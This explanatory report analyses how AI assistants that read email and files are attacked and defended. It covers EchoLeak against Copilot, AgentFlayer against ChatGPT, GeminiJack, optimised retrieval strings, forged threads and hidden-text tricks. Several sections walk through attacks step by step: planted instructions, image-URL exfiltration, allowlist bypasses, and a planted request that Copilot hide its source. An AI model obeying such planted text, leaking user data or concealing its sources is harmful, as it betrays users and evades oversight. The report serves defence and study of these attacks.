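They searched for any email containing a character from the Tags block. Their first version kept matching harmless messages with English, Scottish or Welsh flag emoji, so they excluded those. The remaining matches came mostly from email security products and from researchers who were testing or forwarding such messages. Because legitimate email has so few other uses for these characters, any sudden rise would point to an attacker.

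On 9 February 2026, the number of messages matching the search rose to more than 1.3 million, from about 21,000 the day before. Weekday totals stayed between 1 million and 2.37 million at first, fell by roughly 80% by late March, and dropped sharply again after 15 May. The sender stopped almost completely every weekend. About 96% of the matches came from a group of domains with names suggesting business loans, and nearly all of their mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service.

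When the researchers read a sample, they found no instructions to an AI system. The sender had put a single invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding". People saw the normal word, but a filter searching for it would miss it. Filters that use machine learning could have trouble too, because they divide text into familiar pieces and the extra character breaks those up. The trick seems to have gained the sender little, at least with Microsoft's customers, because Defender flagged over 99% of the messages using methods that did not depend on noticing the invisible characters, such as checking the reputation of the sender and the links.

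This evidence has gaps. Microsoft does not give the sample size, and hidden instructions could be too rare to appear in the sample. At 1.3 million messages a day, even one message in 100,000 with hidden instructions would mean 13 a day. The search also covered only tag characters, so it would have missed white text, HTML comments and the zero-width characters that Barracuda describes. The daily counts end in June, four months before the invoice fraud.

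Still, Bertiger and Wescott, researchers at Sublime, reached much the same view from a different set of emails and a different kind of hidden text. Writing in spring 2026, they found that attackers mostly used hidden text to make a malicious email look harmless to a filter. One fake cloud-storage notice contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter at size zero. A fake health-insurance message contained a passage from a romance novel in a colour almost identical to the background. Sublime counts such padding as prompt injection, although it contains no instructions. The more widely reported kind, which contains instructions for an AI system to misbehave, made up less than 1% of what they saw.

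Even the padding may not work. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", although there were a few dozen distinct cases that week.

When real emails did contain something closer to an instruction, it was usually still aimed at a filter. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from 6 September 2025 with hidden text telling a language model to classify the email as benign. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, found a password-stealing campaign with text that imitated web browser data, followed by sentences written as if an AI system were explaining its rules. They thought the attackers wanted an AI scanner to mistake this text for its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link above it. It can also be hard to tell what attackers intended. The researcher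 behind another case, reported in TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, admitted that the hidden text might have been meaningless filler or a false trail.

Attackers have more reason to target filters than agents, because nearly every email has to get past a filter, while only some recipients have an agent, and fewer have one that can forward mail. For this reason, Bertiger and Wescott expected few real attacks on mailbox agents until such agents became common. The October invoice fraud may be an early sign of that change, but it is only one campaign, and the attackers still wrote a complete fraud for the human reader.

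### Giving the agent only what a person would see

The obvious fix is to remove hidden text before the model receives the email. Figueroa, Barracuda and Microsoft all recommend some form of this. The case for it does not depend on how many attackers target agents, because the same cleaning that would delete an invisible instruction to an agent would also restore the word "funding" for a filter.

Some hidden text has an honest purpose, so removing it has a cost.

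| What the developer removes | Honest use | What the agent loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HTML comments | Notes and special code for particular mail programs | Almost nothing |
| Text of size zero, or in the background colour | Inbox previews, layouts for other screens | Very little, as most of it repeats visible text |
| Tag characters | English, Scottish and Welsh flags | Three flags, unless the developer makes an exception |
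| Zero-width characters | Spelling in Persian and some Indian scripts, combined emoji | Correct spelling in those languages |
| Image descriptions and text for screen readers | Making email usable for blind people | The content of emails that consist mainly of pictures |

The last row is the most serious. A shop may send its whole message as one picture, with a written description for people who cannot see the picture. An agent that reads only text needs that description as much as a blind customer does. If the agent works for a blind user, removing the description would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

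The developer could keep any text that a screen reader would read aloud and remove only the text that is hidden from everyone. That rule would have caught Sublime's invoice emails, because the attacker had marked the instruction so that screen readers would skip it. But another attacker could leave out that mark or put the instruction in an image description. Blind recipients would then hear the instruction and might report it, while most sighted recipients would not know it was there.

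Deciding what counts as visible is also difficult. A rule that looks for white text would have missed the romance novel, which was pale blue on a slightly paler blue. The two colours differed by 5 in red, 3 in green and 2 in blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. The developer has to compare each piece of text with its background and choose how much contrast a person needs to see it.

Microsoft's email filter can avoid hidden text by taking a picture of the message and using character recognition to read the words in it. The filter doesn't need a list of hiding methods, because text that isn't visible in the picture does not reach the next stage. An agent could also work from such a picture, but it would lose image descriptions and the addresses behind links. It would also sometimes misread a word or an account number, which matters on an invoice. A safer design might compare the picture with the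 email's underlying text and hold back any email whose text contains sentences missing from the picture. Microsoft's count suggests that this would work well for tag characters, which legitimate mail rarely contains. The same rule would need many exceptions for ordinary hidden text, because it is so common in newsletters.

### A forged thread in plain sight

Removing hidden text does not remove planted instructions that are visible. An indirect prompt injection needs no special format, and a plain text file can contain one (Microsoft, 2025). However, once the hidden text is gone, a user who checks the email can find any instruction that remains. That helps when the agent drafts a reply for approval, but much less when it sorts and forwards mail that nobody has opened.

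An attacker may not need to include an instruction. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a demonstration that the security company Forcepoint published in September 2026. In August, its researchers had used hidden HTML to change an AI-written summary. Ben Gibney then led a study of whether a forged conversation could do the same. The team made six test emails, with the forged material in plain view, below 30 blank lines, or hidden by styling. They found that forged content could change the summary without hidden text or anything worded as a command.

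This works because the earlier messages quoted at the bottom of an email are just text in the latest one. The sender can edit or invent them, and the mail program does not check. A model that summarises a thread is supposed to report what the earlier messages said, so if one of them appears to show the finance director approving a payment, an accurate summary will say that the director approved it. A detector that looks for commands will miss the forgery because it contains none, and a picture of the email would show the same forged text.

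Fraudsters already use forged email threads to deceive people on a large scale. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. Each included a fabricated invoice and what looked like a forwarded conversation between the chief executive and the software company ServiceNow. Scholten and Filar's phishing emails also had an unrelated thread at the bottom. The text aimed at AI scanners was in small grey letters between a long blank space and that thread, where anyone who scrolled far enough could have read it.

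An agent with access to the mailbox can search for the original messages in a thread, a check that busy people tend to skip. If the thread includes a reply from the agent's own user that is not in the sent folder, the thread is probably fake. This check would not catch the ServiceNow fraud, because the supposed conversation was between two other parties and the accounts department would never have had a copy. Someone would have to ask the chief executive, using contact details that did not come from the email.

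## Mail from strangers stored beside private mail

Anyone who knows an email address can put a message in its owner's mailbox, beside contracts, payslips and medical letters. People rely on this because it lets a new customer or an old friend write without asking permission first. It also lets in unwanted messages, which people glance at and delete.

Many mail programs also fetch remote images automatically. An email can contain the web address of an image instead of the image itself, and the program requests the image from the sender's server when it displays the email. If the sender uses a different image address for each recipient, the sender can tell from the requests who opened the email and when.

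When an AI agent reads a mailbox, a stranger's email can give it instructions, and an image in its reply can send private data out. If the reply includes an image whose address ends in "offer-4.2-million", the program that displays the reply sends those words to whoever runs the image's server in order to load the image. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in June 2025, combined a stranger's email with an automatically loaded image.

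### How EchoLeak worked

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack, which was demonstrated by Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open or click anything from the attacker, but the victim does have to use Copilot at some point. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analysed the published accounts without reproducing the attack. They assume an employee who asks Copilot a question at least occasionally.

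1. Delivery: the attacker sent an employee an email. Any sender's address would do, and the email was plain text with no malware for a filter to find.
2. Retrieval: the employee later asked Copilot about some ordinary work matter, and Copilot's search returned part of the email.
3. Interpretation: Microsoft had a classifier that looked for planted instructions. This email never mentioned AI and seemed to address its human recipient, so the classifier let it through and the model followed it.
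4. Action: Copilot picked out the most sensitive information it had in front of it and wrote that into the address of an image in its reply.
5. Route out: the employee's browser tried to display the image, which sent the address and the private data in it to the attacker's server.

Two more protections failed near the end of the attack. Copilot removed outside links from its replies, but it did not recognise every way of writing one. The browser would load images only from a list of about 30 approved addresses, but a Microsoft service on that list would fetch an outside address on request. The researchers' first version needed the victim to click a link, and another early version needed the victim to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site.

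The planted text also included a request that the "recipient" never refer to the email, so Copilot did not list the email among its sources. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have noticed only a broken image.

Copilot could not send email on its own, but the attack only needed it to write an answer. Every assistant can do that, so taking away Copilot's other tools would not have prevented the theft. The attacker could get whatever was in the model's input at that moment, including the earlier conversation and any files or messages Copilot had found. That is much less than the whole mailbox, but it included the material that mattered, because Copilot had searched for what the user asked about.

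In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those attacks also put private data into a link, but they worked only if someone clicked the link.

### Severity, fix and possible victims

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published advisory CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said in the advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack and that users did not need to do anything. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because victims would have had little to notice.

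Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, according to the official record republished by GCVE (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. Both judged that the attack was easy, required no account and could cause a serious loss of confidential data. Microsoft gave the higher score because it also judged that the harm could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker could tamper with some information.

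It is less clear whether a different setting would have protected anyone, because Aim Security gave two answers. Its question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, says that Copilot's default configuration very likely put organisations at risk and that they could configure Copilot to ignore external email. But Ravia's article says that, as far as the researchers know, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack.

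*Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat* (Ferreira, 2025) reproduces a Microsoft plan from April 2025 to let administrators decide which emails Copilot could summarise. Microsoft intended to offer a preview in May and release the control in June. Administrators therefore probably had no way to keep outside mail away from Copilot in January, when Aim Labs found the flaw.

### Why the search finds a stranger's email

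Many assistants search by meaning. An embedding model turns each stored text, and the user's question, into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The system then compares the question's list with that of every stored text, usually by cosine similarity. For two lists u and v, this is u·v ÷ (|u| × |v|), which runs from −1 to 1. The texts with the highest scores, perhaps the top five, go to the language model.

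This calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so a stranger's email about parental leave can outrank the personnel department's policy if the email's wording is closer to the question.

An email on one subject would match only a few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a very long one covering many subjects. Search systems often split long texts into chunks and give each chunk its own list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers headed each part of the email as a complete guide to a common workplace subject, such as leave or onboarding, and repeated the instructions under every heading. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various subjects. Ravia had considered a subtler method, altering characters in the text so that copies of it would match different questions. But the researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, and the plain headings worked well enough.

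*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a search would retrieve planted text. Most earlier experiments had assumed that the model would receive the text, for example by having the user ask about the latest email. Chang and colleagues added planted texts to 11 public document collections, with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents each, and tried 100 questions on each. A planted instruction with no special preparation never reached the top five results.

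They then put a short string of tokens in front of the instruction to raise its score. A program found the string by trial and error:

1. It generated 5,000 random strings of ten tokens.
2. It put each one in front of the planted instruction and measured how similar the result was to the expected question.
3. It kept the best fifth and made their tokens more likely in the next round. For each position in the string, a token's new probability was 0.45 times its old probability plus 0.55 times its share among the best strings.
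4. It repeated this for 30 rounds and used the best string.

This takes up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 per question with one of OpenAI's models. With five to ten added tokens, the planted text reached the top five almost every time in seven of the 11 collections. In two harder collections, about 15 added tokens usually got it there more than 80% of the time.

The size of the collection made no clear difference to whether the attack succeeded. The attack failed mainly when at least five genuine documents matched the question very closely. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. A user is therefore most exposed when asking about a topic that few messages in the mailbox cover well.

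### What happened in a real mailbox

Chang and colleagues also tested agents on emails from Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. They chose one employee's mailbox, had a model write ten questions the employee might often ask, and planted one email for each question. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the planted email began with both the optimised string and the expected question.

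| What the agent did | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the attacker's chosen answer | 16% | 4% |
| Sent an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Passed on instructions that copy themselves | 18% | 64% |
| Sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Ran a program that steals login keys, as a single agent | 2% | 22% |
| Ran the same program, in a team of agents | 80% | 36% |

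The 80% figure highlighted in the paper's summary applies only to GPT-4o in a team of agents. The researchers suggest that the agent running the program never saw the email behind it and trusted the program because it came from a teammate. A GPT-4o agent working alone almost always failed to run the program, but it readily emailed the whole contact list, a task that looks more like office work.

Attackers may not need the optimised string. When the researchers just repeated the expected question at the top of the email, the email reached the top five every time in four of the five GPT-4o tests, and 56% of the time in the fifth. Anyone who can guess the question can do this without technical skill. EchoLeak's headings used much the same idea.

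The results have several limits. The attacker has to know or guess which embedding model the system uses, because strings made for one model often fail on another. Strings made with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. The researchers tested only search by embeddings and acknowledge that adding keyword search, or a second model that re-sorts the results, could weaken the attack. They also put the planted emails straight into the collection, bypassing any spam filter. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the success rates may not apply to current models, but the finding about search does not depend on which model reads the results.

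### Spam filters let some spam through on purpose

A spam filter can mistakenly deliver spam, which wastes a second or two of the recipient's time, or hide a genuine email, which may make them miss a job offer. Since the second mistake is so much worse, it makes sense for a filter to deliver borderline messages and let the recipient delete any spam.

Suppose, for illustration, that a delivered spam message causes a person 1 unit of trouble and a lost genuine message causes 100. If p is the probability that a message is spam, the filter should hold the message back only when p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 100, or when p is above about 99%. Now suppose an agent also reads the mailbox and sometimes acts on spam, raising the average trouble from a delivered spam message to 25 units. The filter should then hold back any message with p above 80%.

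Tightening the filter for everyone would lose more genuine mail. A mail system could instead keep delivering doubtful messages to the person but withhold them from the agent. In the example, those would be messages with a spam probability between 80% and 99%. This would help against ordinary fraud that an agent might repeat or act on, but much less against an email like EchoLeak's, which may get a low spam score.

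A good assistant could also help sort the mail. A Windows Central writer complains in *Outlook let spam flood my inbox, but Copilot caught it instantly* that Outlook delivers spam that Copilot can recognise. This is one person's experience. An assistant also has to read a message to recognise it as spam, and an instruction planted in the message could take effect then, unless the model doing the sorting has no tools and no access to other mail.

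### Agents and the spam folder

The spam folder protects an agent only if the agent doesn't read the messages in it. Google's main interface for programs that read Gmail leaves spam out of its results by default. Google's *Method*, a reference page for developers, describes an option to include spam and deleted messages, and de Mello's *Gmail API* explains that this option is off unless the developer turns it on. A program can still request the spam folder by name.

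Google also runs a Gmail server for agents. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents call tools and read data in other products. If an agent gives no search terms, the server lists all threads except those in spam and trash, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. But agents can also use the server to move messages out of spam, according to Google's setup guide. A user waiting for a confirmation email might reasonably ask an agent to check the spam folder. The agent would then read the messages that the filter rated most dangerous, and could move one to the inbox.

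Microsoft's default is broader than Gmail's. Microsoft says that a request for messages through Microsoft Graph, its interface for developers, returns "all the messages" in the mailbox, including those in the Deleted Items folder. This presumably includes the junk folder, though the description doesn't mention it. A developer can avoid this by requesting a single folder, such as the inbox, as Microsoft's *List messages* describes. Developers therefore have to choose the safer option with Microsoft, while Gmail applies it by default.

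Copilot in Outlook also works with junk mail. Windows Central's writer saw the Copilot button in the junk folder as well as the inbox, and Microsoft says users can tell Copilot to mark messages as junk or not junk.

Some developers have chosen narrower defaults. Arcade, for example, offers a Gmail tool for agents that leaves out obviously automated threads, identified by "no-reply" addresses and Gmail categories such as promotions and social updates. This greatly reduces what the agent has to read, but it gives little protection against fraud, because a fraudster who writes like a person will usually avoid those categories. It also hides useful automated mail such as receipts and delivery notices.

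### Keeping outside mail out of the search

Microsoft now has a control that would stop an attack like EchoLeak at the second step. *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) announced a rule that prevents Copilot from citing, summarising or otherwise using email from outside the organisation. People can still read the email. The rule is off by default. Microsoft began a public preview in June 2026 and has since postponed the general release to June 2027, two years after it disclosed EchoLeak.

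According to Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, the rule compares the sender's domain with a list of the organisation's own domains and does not inspect the content. An attacker therefore cannot get past it with clever wording. Like Google's known-senders setting, though, it does not stop an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account.

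Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) reports an independent test. With the rule on, Copilot could not find a message from Google that was still in the inbox. The rule also applies to old mail, so Copilot can answer the same question differently once the rule is on. The biggest drawback, according to the article, is that the rule treats mail between linked Microsoft 365 organisations in one corporate group as external. Some people will object that the rule blocks too much valuable information from partners and other outsiders. For them, the article suggests applying it only to people likely to be targeted, such as executives.

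Asböck found that Copilot tells users when the rule has withheld something. Without such a notice, a user who asked whether a customer had replied might wrongly conclude that the customer had not.

A narrower rule could exclude only unknown senders, as Google's stricter calendar setting does for invitations. Reddy and Gujral propose that the assistant use internal sources by default, bring in outside mail only when the user asks for it, and never combine the two in one answer. These rules would interfere with different requests.

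| Request | All outside mail excluded | Unknown senders excluded | Outside and internal material kept apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did the finance team decide? | Works | Works | Works |
| What did our usual supplier quote? | Fails | Works | Works |
| Who applied for the job this week? | Fails | Mostly fails | Works |
| When is my flight? | Fails | Fails unless the airline counts as known | Works |
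| Does the supplier's quote fit our budget? | Fails | Works | Fails |

The flight is a problem because people seldom write to the address that sends their tickets. A product could treat companies the user has bought from as known senders, but it would need a reliable way to identify them. The budget question is harder to solve because comparing an outsider's document with an internal one is a large part of office work.

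Keeping strangers' mail apart from private mail has the strongest security case, because the product doesn't have to decide which strangers are safe. If the model sees only outside mail, a planted instruction can't make it leak internal secrets. The product would also have to start each such request without the earlier conversation, which may contain secrets too. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the assistant never uses unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. But in their table of defences, they mark an internal-only default as failing to stop the zero-click theft. They ran no experiments, and the written argument is more convincing than the table, since a model cannot follow instructions in an email it never receives.

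### Labelling strangers' mail

A developer can keep all five requests in the table working by letting the model read everything and marking strangers' mail as untrusted. Reddy and Gujral suggest putting tags around outside text and telling the model never to carry out commands inside the tags.

Ordinary email is full of legitimate requests. When a customer writes "please send the new price list to our buyer", the user may well want the agent to do it. A label identifies the text as a stranger's, but the model still has to decide which of the stranger's requests to act on. Considus, which makes a mail server for agents, says in *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) that it labels text from attachments this way and that such a label is "only advice".

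Considus therefore adds two rules that do not depend on the model. The first is a setting that removes the tools for sending mail, so the agent can only write drafts. The second prevents the agent from writing to an address that has appeared only in the text of a message or an attachment. The address must first appear in a field such as "From" or "Cc", unless the user adds it to a list that the agent cannot edit.

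The address rule would block the customer's request above if the buyer had never been part of the correspondence, so the user would have to send that email personally. The rule might not have stopped the invoice fraud of October 2026, in which hidden text contained instructions for agents to forward an invoice to the victim's own accounts department, because a financial controller had probably already corresponded with that mailbox, if it existed. Neither rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because that attack did not rely on the agent sending email.

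### Replies without remote images

Blocking remote images in assistants' replies would have stopped the zero-click version of EchoLeak at its last step. Users would lose only some product photos, maps and charts that the assistant had found on other websites. The assistant could still summarise mail, answer questions, write drafts and show pictures stored in the user's own files, as long as displaying the pictures did not send a request to anyone else's server.

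Microsoft's approved list was a partial version of this default, and its failure shows why a list is risky. Each approved service has to be safe even when an attacker writes the address, and large companies run many services that legitimately fetch outside pages. A product that loads no remote images in replies avoids the problem. If a product needs to load some, the developer has to check that no approved service forwards requests to an outside server.

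If a mail program is set to load images, an agent that opens spam in it may reveal to the spammer that the address is active, even though the user has never looked at the email. An agent that reads only the text does not reveal this.

Blocking images removes one way of stealing data without requiring the product to judge a sender or interpret a message, and users would barely notice the change. It doesn't prevent data from being sent through a link that the user clicks, and a chat app that fetches link previews can send the same data without a click. The planted email also stays in the mailbox, where it can still distort a summary or cause the agent to delete something.

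## Files shared too widely and files shared by strangers

Assistants that search mail usually search files too, and two sharing defaults affect what they find. The first determines how many colleagues can open a shared file. If too many can, an assistant can reveal a secret without any attacker being involved. The second lets outsiders share a document with someone who never asked for it, and that document can contain planted instructions.

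### How a file opens to a whole company

In Microsoft 365, people can share a file by sending a link or by giving a group permission to open it. Microsoft offers three main kinds of link. An "Anyone" link works for whoever has it, without signing in. A "People in your organization" link works for any employee who has it. A "Specific people" link works only for the people the sender names. Nobody can guess the first two kinds of link, but anyone who has one can pass it on.

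Users can share a folder with a group without creating a link. SharePoint has a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", and adding it to a folder gives every employee access.

Default sharing settings have tended to be broad. Microsoft lets employees create "Anyone" links unless an administrator blocks them. Company-wide links never expire unless the sender or an administrator sets a limit. The University of Illinois' *Microsoft 365 Default Sharing Link Change* told staff that their default link had let anyone in the organisation open a file, and that links could reach "an unanticipated audience" when people passed them around. The university changed the default to "People you choose". The University of Miami had made a similar change in August 2023.

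Someone who sends a report to five colleagues often doesn't mind if a sixth reads it, and a company-wide link means the sixth doesn't have to ask for access. Microsoft warns that links limited to specific people hinder broad sharing inside an organisation. The convenience of company-wide links had little downside while people did all the searching.

### From a sharing link to an answer

An assistant can respect every permission and still reveal a salary file. The following example is invented, but its rules about links are Microsoft's. The personnel manager of a 600-person company keeps everyone's pay in a spreadsheet on a SharePoint site.

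1. The manager needs 12 department heads to check the figures, so she emails each of them a company-wide link.
2. A link has to be activated before Copilot can use the file, a step Microsoft calls redemption. This normally takes a click. But when someone sends the link by Outlook email, by Teams chat or from the sharing window, Microsoft redeems it automatically for up to 100 individual recipients. Copilot can now find the spreadsheet for all 12 heads, even those who never open it.
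3. One head forwards the email to eight team leaders because of a comment further down. The link works for them too, and Outlook presumably redeems it in the same way.
4. Six months later, a team leader who is preparing for a pay review asks Copilot what senior analysts earn at the company.
5. Copilot searches the files the team leader has permission to open. The spreadsheet is the best match, and the answer includes colleagues' names and salaries.

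Besides the manager, 20 people can now find out from Copilot what all 600 employees are paid, and no permission check has failed. The other 579 still can't, although the link is "company-wide". Even if the manager had posted the link in a Teams channel or sent it to a mailing list, each person would have had to click it first. The group permission "Everyone except external users" is more dangerous. If she had saved the spreadsheet in a folder open to that group, Copilot could have used it to answer questions from all 600 employees straight away.

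Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives the example of Alex, a marketing specialist at a fictional company, who asks Copilot about budgets and gets information from a budgeting site he should not be able to see. Most people do not know the site exists, so its owner has never set the permissions properly and nobody has noticed the mistake.

### How common oversharing is

Microsoft, which sells Copilot, calls oversharing "one of the most common risks" for organisations that introduce the product, but gives no figure. There seems to be no independent measurement of how many companies have the problem or how many files it affects.

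Until recently, a company's administrators could see which SharePoint sites used the "Everyone" groups, but not which files this exposed. A report announced in Microsoft's *New report on Everyone except external users* (2026) has listed the individual files since August. The report does not change permissions, so somebody still has to decide who needs each file.

Microsoft's *We will remove the EEEU sharing permission from root web* (2025) announced that the company would remove the "Everyone except external users" permission from the top level of every user's OneDrive, which stores a person's own work files, and from its main document library. Microsoft described the permission's presence there as inadvertent and scheduled the removal for April to September 2025. Administrators did not have to do anything. Any person or program that had relied on the permission lost access, except to particular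 files that someone had separately shared with them.

That change applied to files people already had, whereas most changes to sharing defaults affect only new links and leave old ones in place. Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links* (2026) describes a new time limit that administrators can impose on company-wide links, but Microsoft did not impose one itself. Office 365 IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Clamps Down on Company-Wide Sharing Links* (2026) reports that the limit can be 7 to 730 days.

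If employees create 1,000 company-wide links a month and none expire, 60,000 are active after five years. A 60-day expiry limit would keep the number at about 2,000, and the longest limit would keep it at about 24,000.

Office 365 IT Pros sees no reason to let sharing links last more than 60 days, because someone who has not used a file within two months is unlikely to discover it later. That describes people well, but Copilot can find a file from a forgotten link as easily as one from yesterday's link, provided the link has been redeemed. This makes the case for a limit stronger.

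Office 365 IT Pros says the limit does not affect old links, while Microsoft says it will apply once somebody uses an old link again. Either way, an old link that nobody clicks stays active, and the people who redeemed it years ago can presumably still find the file through Copilot.

### Hiding files from Copilot

Correcting permissions takes time, so Microsoft has offered two tools that limit what Copilot can find without changing those permissions. Both are off by default.

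The older tool, Restricted SharePoint Search, limits Copilot and company-wide search to a list of up to 100 approved sites, plus a user's own files and messages, files from sites the user often visits, files the user has viewed or worked on, and files that colleagues have shared directly with the user. In Microsoft's example, an administrator leaves the budgeting site off the list and Copilot stops using it to answer Alex. The tool would not stop Copilot from using the pay spreadsheet to answer the 12 department heads, because the manager shared it with them directly.

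The newer tool works the other way round. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes how an administrator can pick risky sites to hide from Copilot and company-wide search. The tool originally had a similar exception for files a user had recently opened or edited. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would remove the exception in late July, so Copilot would no longer find even recently used files on a hidden site. This would protect the pay spreadsheet, but only because the manager kept it on a SharePoint site. The tool doesn't work on OneDrive, where people keep many of their own files.

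Microsoft warns that hiding too many files makes Copilot's answers inaccurate or incomplete. It also makes ordinary search worse, even for employees who don't use Copilot. Hiding files can take more than a week on a site with over 500,000 items, and until it finishes, Copilot may still answer questions from files the administrator believes are hidden.

CIAOPS's *Restricted SharePoint Search Is Not the Fix You Think It Is* (2026) objects that the older tool hides files without changing their permissions, so anyone who could open a file before still can. The objection is fair, but obscurity was roughly all the protection these files had before Copilot arrived. Restoring it for a few months, while someone corrects the permissions, is a reasonable use of the tool.

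Hiding sites from Copilot is a poor permanent arrangement, partly because the vendor can withdraw the tool that does it. Microsoft will shut down Restricted SharePoint Search on 31 January 2027, without exceptions (*Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search*, 2026). It will not transfer the settings to the newer tool, and it warns that hidden content may become discoverable if administrators do nothing. An organisation that hid its overshared sites in 2025 could therefore find them back in Copilot's answers in February 2027. Switching may also cost more, because the older tool comes with ordinary SharePoint plans and the newer one may require further licences (Berry, *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, 2026).

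### When Copilot summarised confidential emails

Organisations can also mark individual items as sensitive and use data loss prevention (DLP) rules to keep Copilot away from them. In early 2026 this protection failed for some emails, by accident rather than because of an attack.

Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* reports that customers discovered on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential. The organisations had data loss prevention (DLP) rules in place as well as the labels, Underhill reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026). In a notice to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were not affected,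 but replies often quote the messages they answer, so some incoming mail was probably exposed too.

Microsoft began releasing a fix in stages on 10 February, according to Neowin. GMX reported that Microsoft later told the BBC it had updated the configuration worldwide. Microsoft also said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, according to Turner in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*.

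The assurance is plausible, because the emails were in their writers' own folders. But it doesn't address the reason for the rule, which is that an organisation may want an AI system to stay away from a legal draft even when its author is asking. Microsoft could give the same assurance about the pay spreadsheet, since the team leader was authorised to open it.

A software fault like this one differs from a bad default. The administrators had chosen the right setting, but the product ignored it. Nobody wanted the fault, so Microsoft could fix it for every customer at once without removing anything useful. With the pay spreadsheet, the product works as its designers intended, and testing it against the manual would find nothing wrong, so no patch will arrive. Somebody has to choose a different setting, and the people who liked the old one will lose some convenience.

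The fault also shows a weakness in rules for an assistant to ignore data it can technically reach. If the rule fails, the assistant can read the data. Here the ordinary permissions still worked, so the failure did not expose one employee's drafts to another.

### A stranger's document in ChatGPT

A document from an outsider can reach an agent when the user hands it over or when the agent's search finds it. Researchers have demonstrated attacks through both routes.

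Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025, describes a demonstration attack on ChatGPT. OpenAI had recently added Connectors, which let ChatGPT search services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers targeted API keys, the passwords programs use to identify themselves to other programs.

1. The attacker hid an instruction in a document, in tiny white text.
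2. The victim uploaded the document to ChatGPT and asked for a summary.
3. ChatGPT followed the hidden instruction instead and searched the victim's connected Google Drive for API keys.
4. It put the keys into the web address of an image in its reply.
5. The victim's browser requested the image, which sent the keys to the attacker.

The last two steps are the same as in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. OpenAI already knew about this route and checked image addresses before loading them. The check blocked the researchers' first attempt, so they moved the image to a large cloud storage service that the check accepted and that logged every request for them. Zenity Labs reports no later change by OpenAI. It concludes that attackers will find a way to misuse almost any address that a product treats as safe.

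Accounts of the attack differ on how much the victim had to do. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* says the attacker only had to share the document with the victim. In Zenity's own post, the victim has to upload it. Zenity still calls the attack "0click", but uploading a stranger's file to an assistant is a deliberate step, even if many people do it every day.

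If the upload was necessary, the default for incoming files mattered little, because an email attachment would have worked just as well. Broad editing permissions inside a company matter more, because they increase the number of files one employee can tamper with. Zenity Labs points out that a malicious employee could add hidden instructions to every document they can edit and wait for a colleague to upload one.

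### A stranger's document in a company search

GeminiJack, a demonstration that Noma Security published on 8 December 2025, did not need an upload. It worked on Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for large organisations, and on Vertex AI Search, a related product for building search tools. An organisation chooses in advance which sources Gemini Enterprise can search, such as Gmail, Calendar and Docs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the system then has permanent access to them for every question.

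SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes an attack that used the sharing default. The attacker shared a Google Doc about budgets that contained an instruction for Gemini, and turned off the notification to the victim. When an employee later asked Gemini Enterprise for the company's budgets, the search retrieved the attacker's document along with the real ones, and Gemini followed the instruction. It searched for whatever the attacker had specified, such as every document containing the word "salary" or "confidential", and sent the results out in an image address. The employee still got a normal answer. An email or calendar invitation could also carry the instruction.

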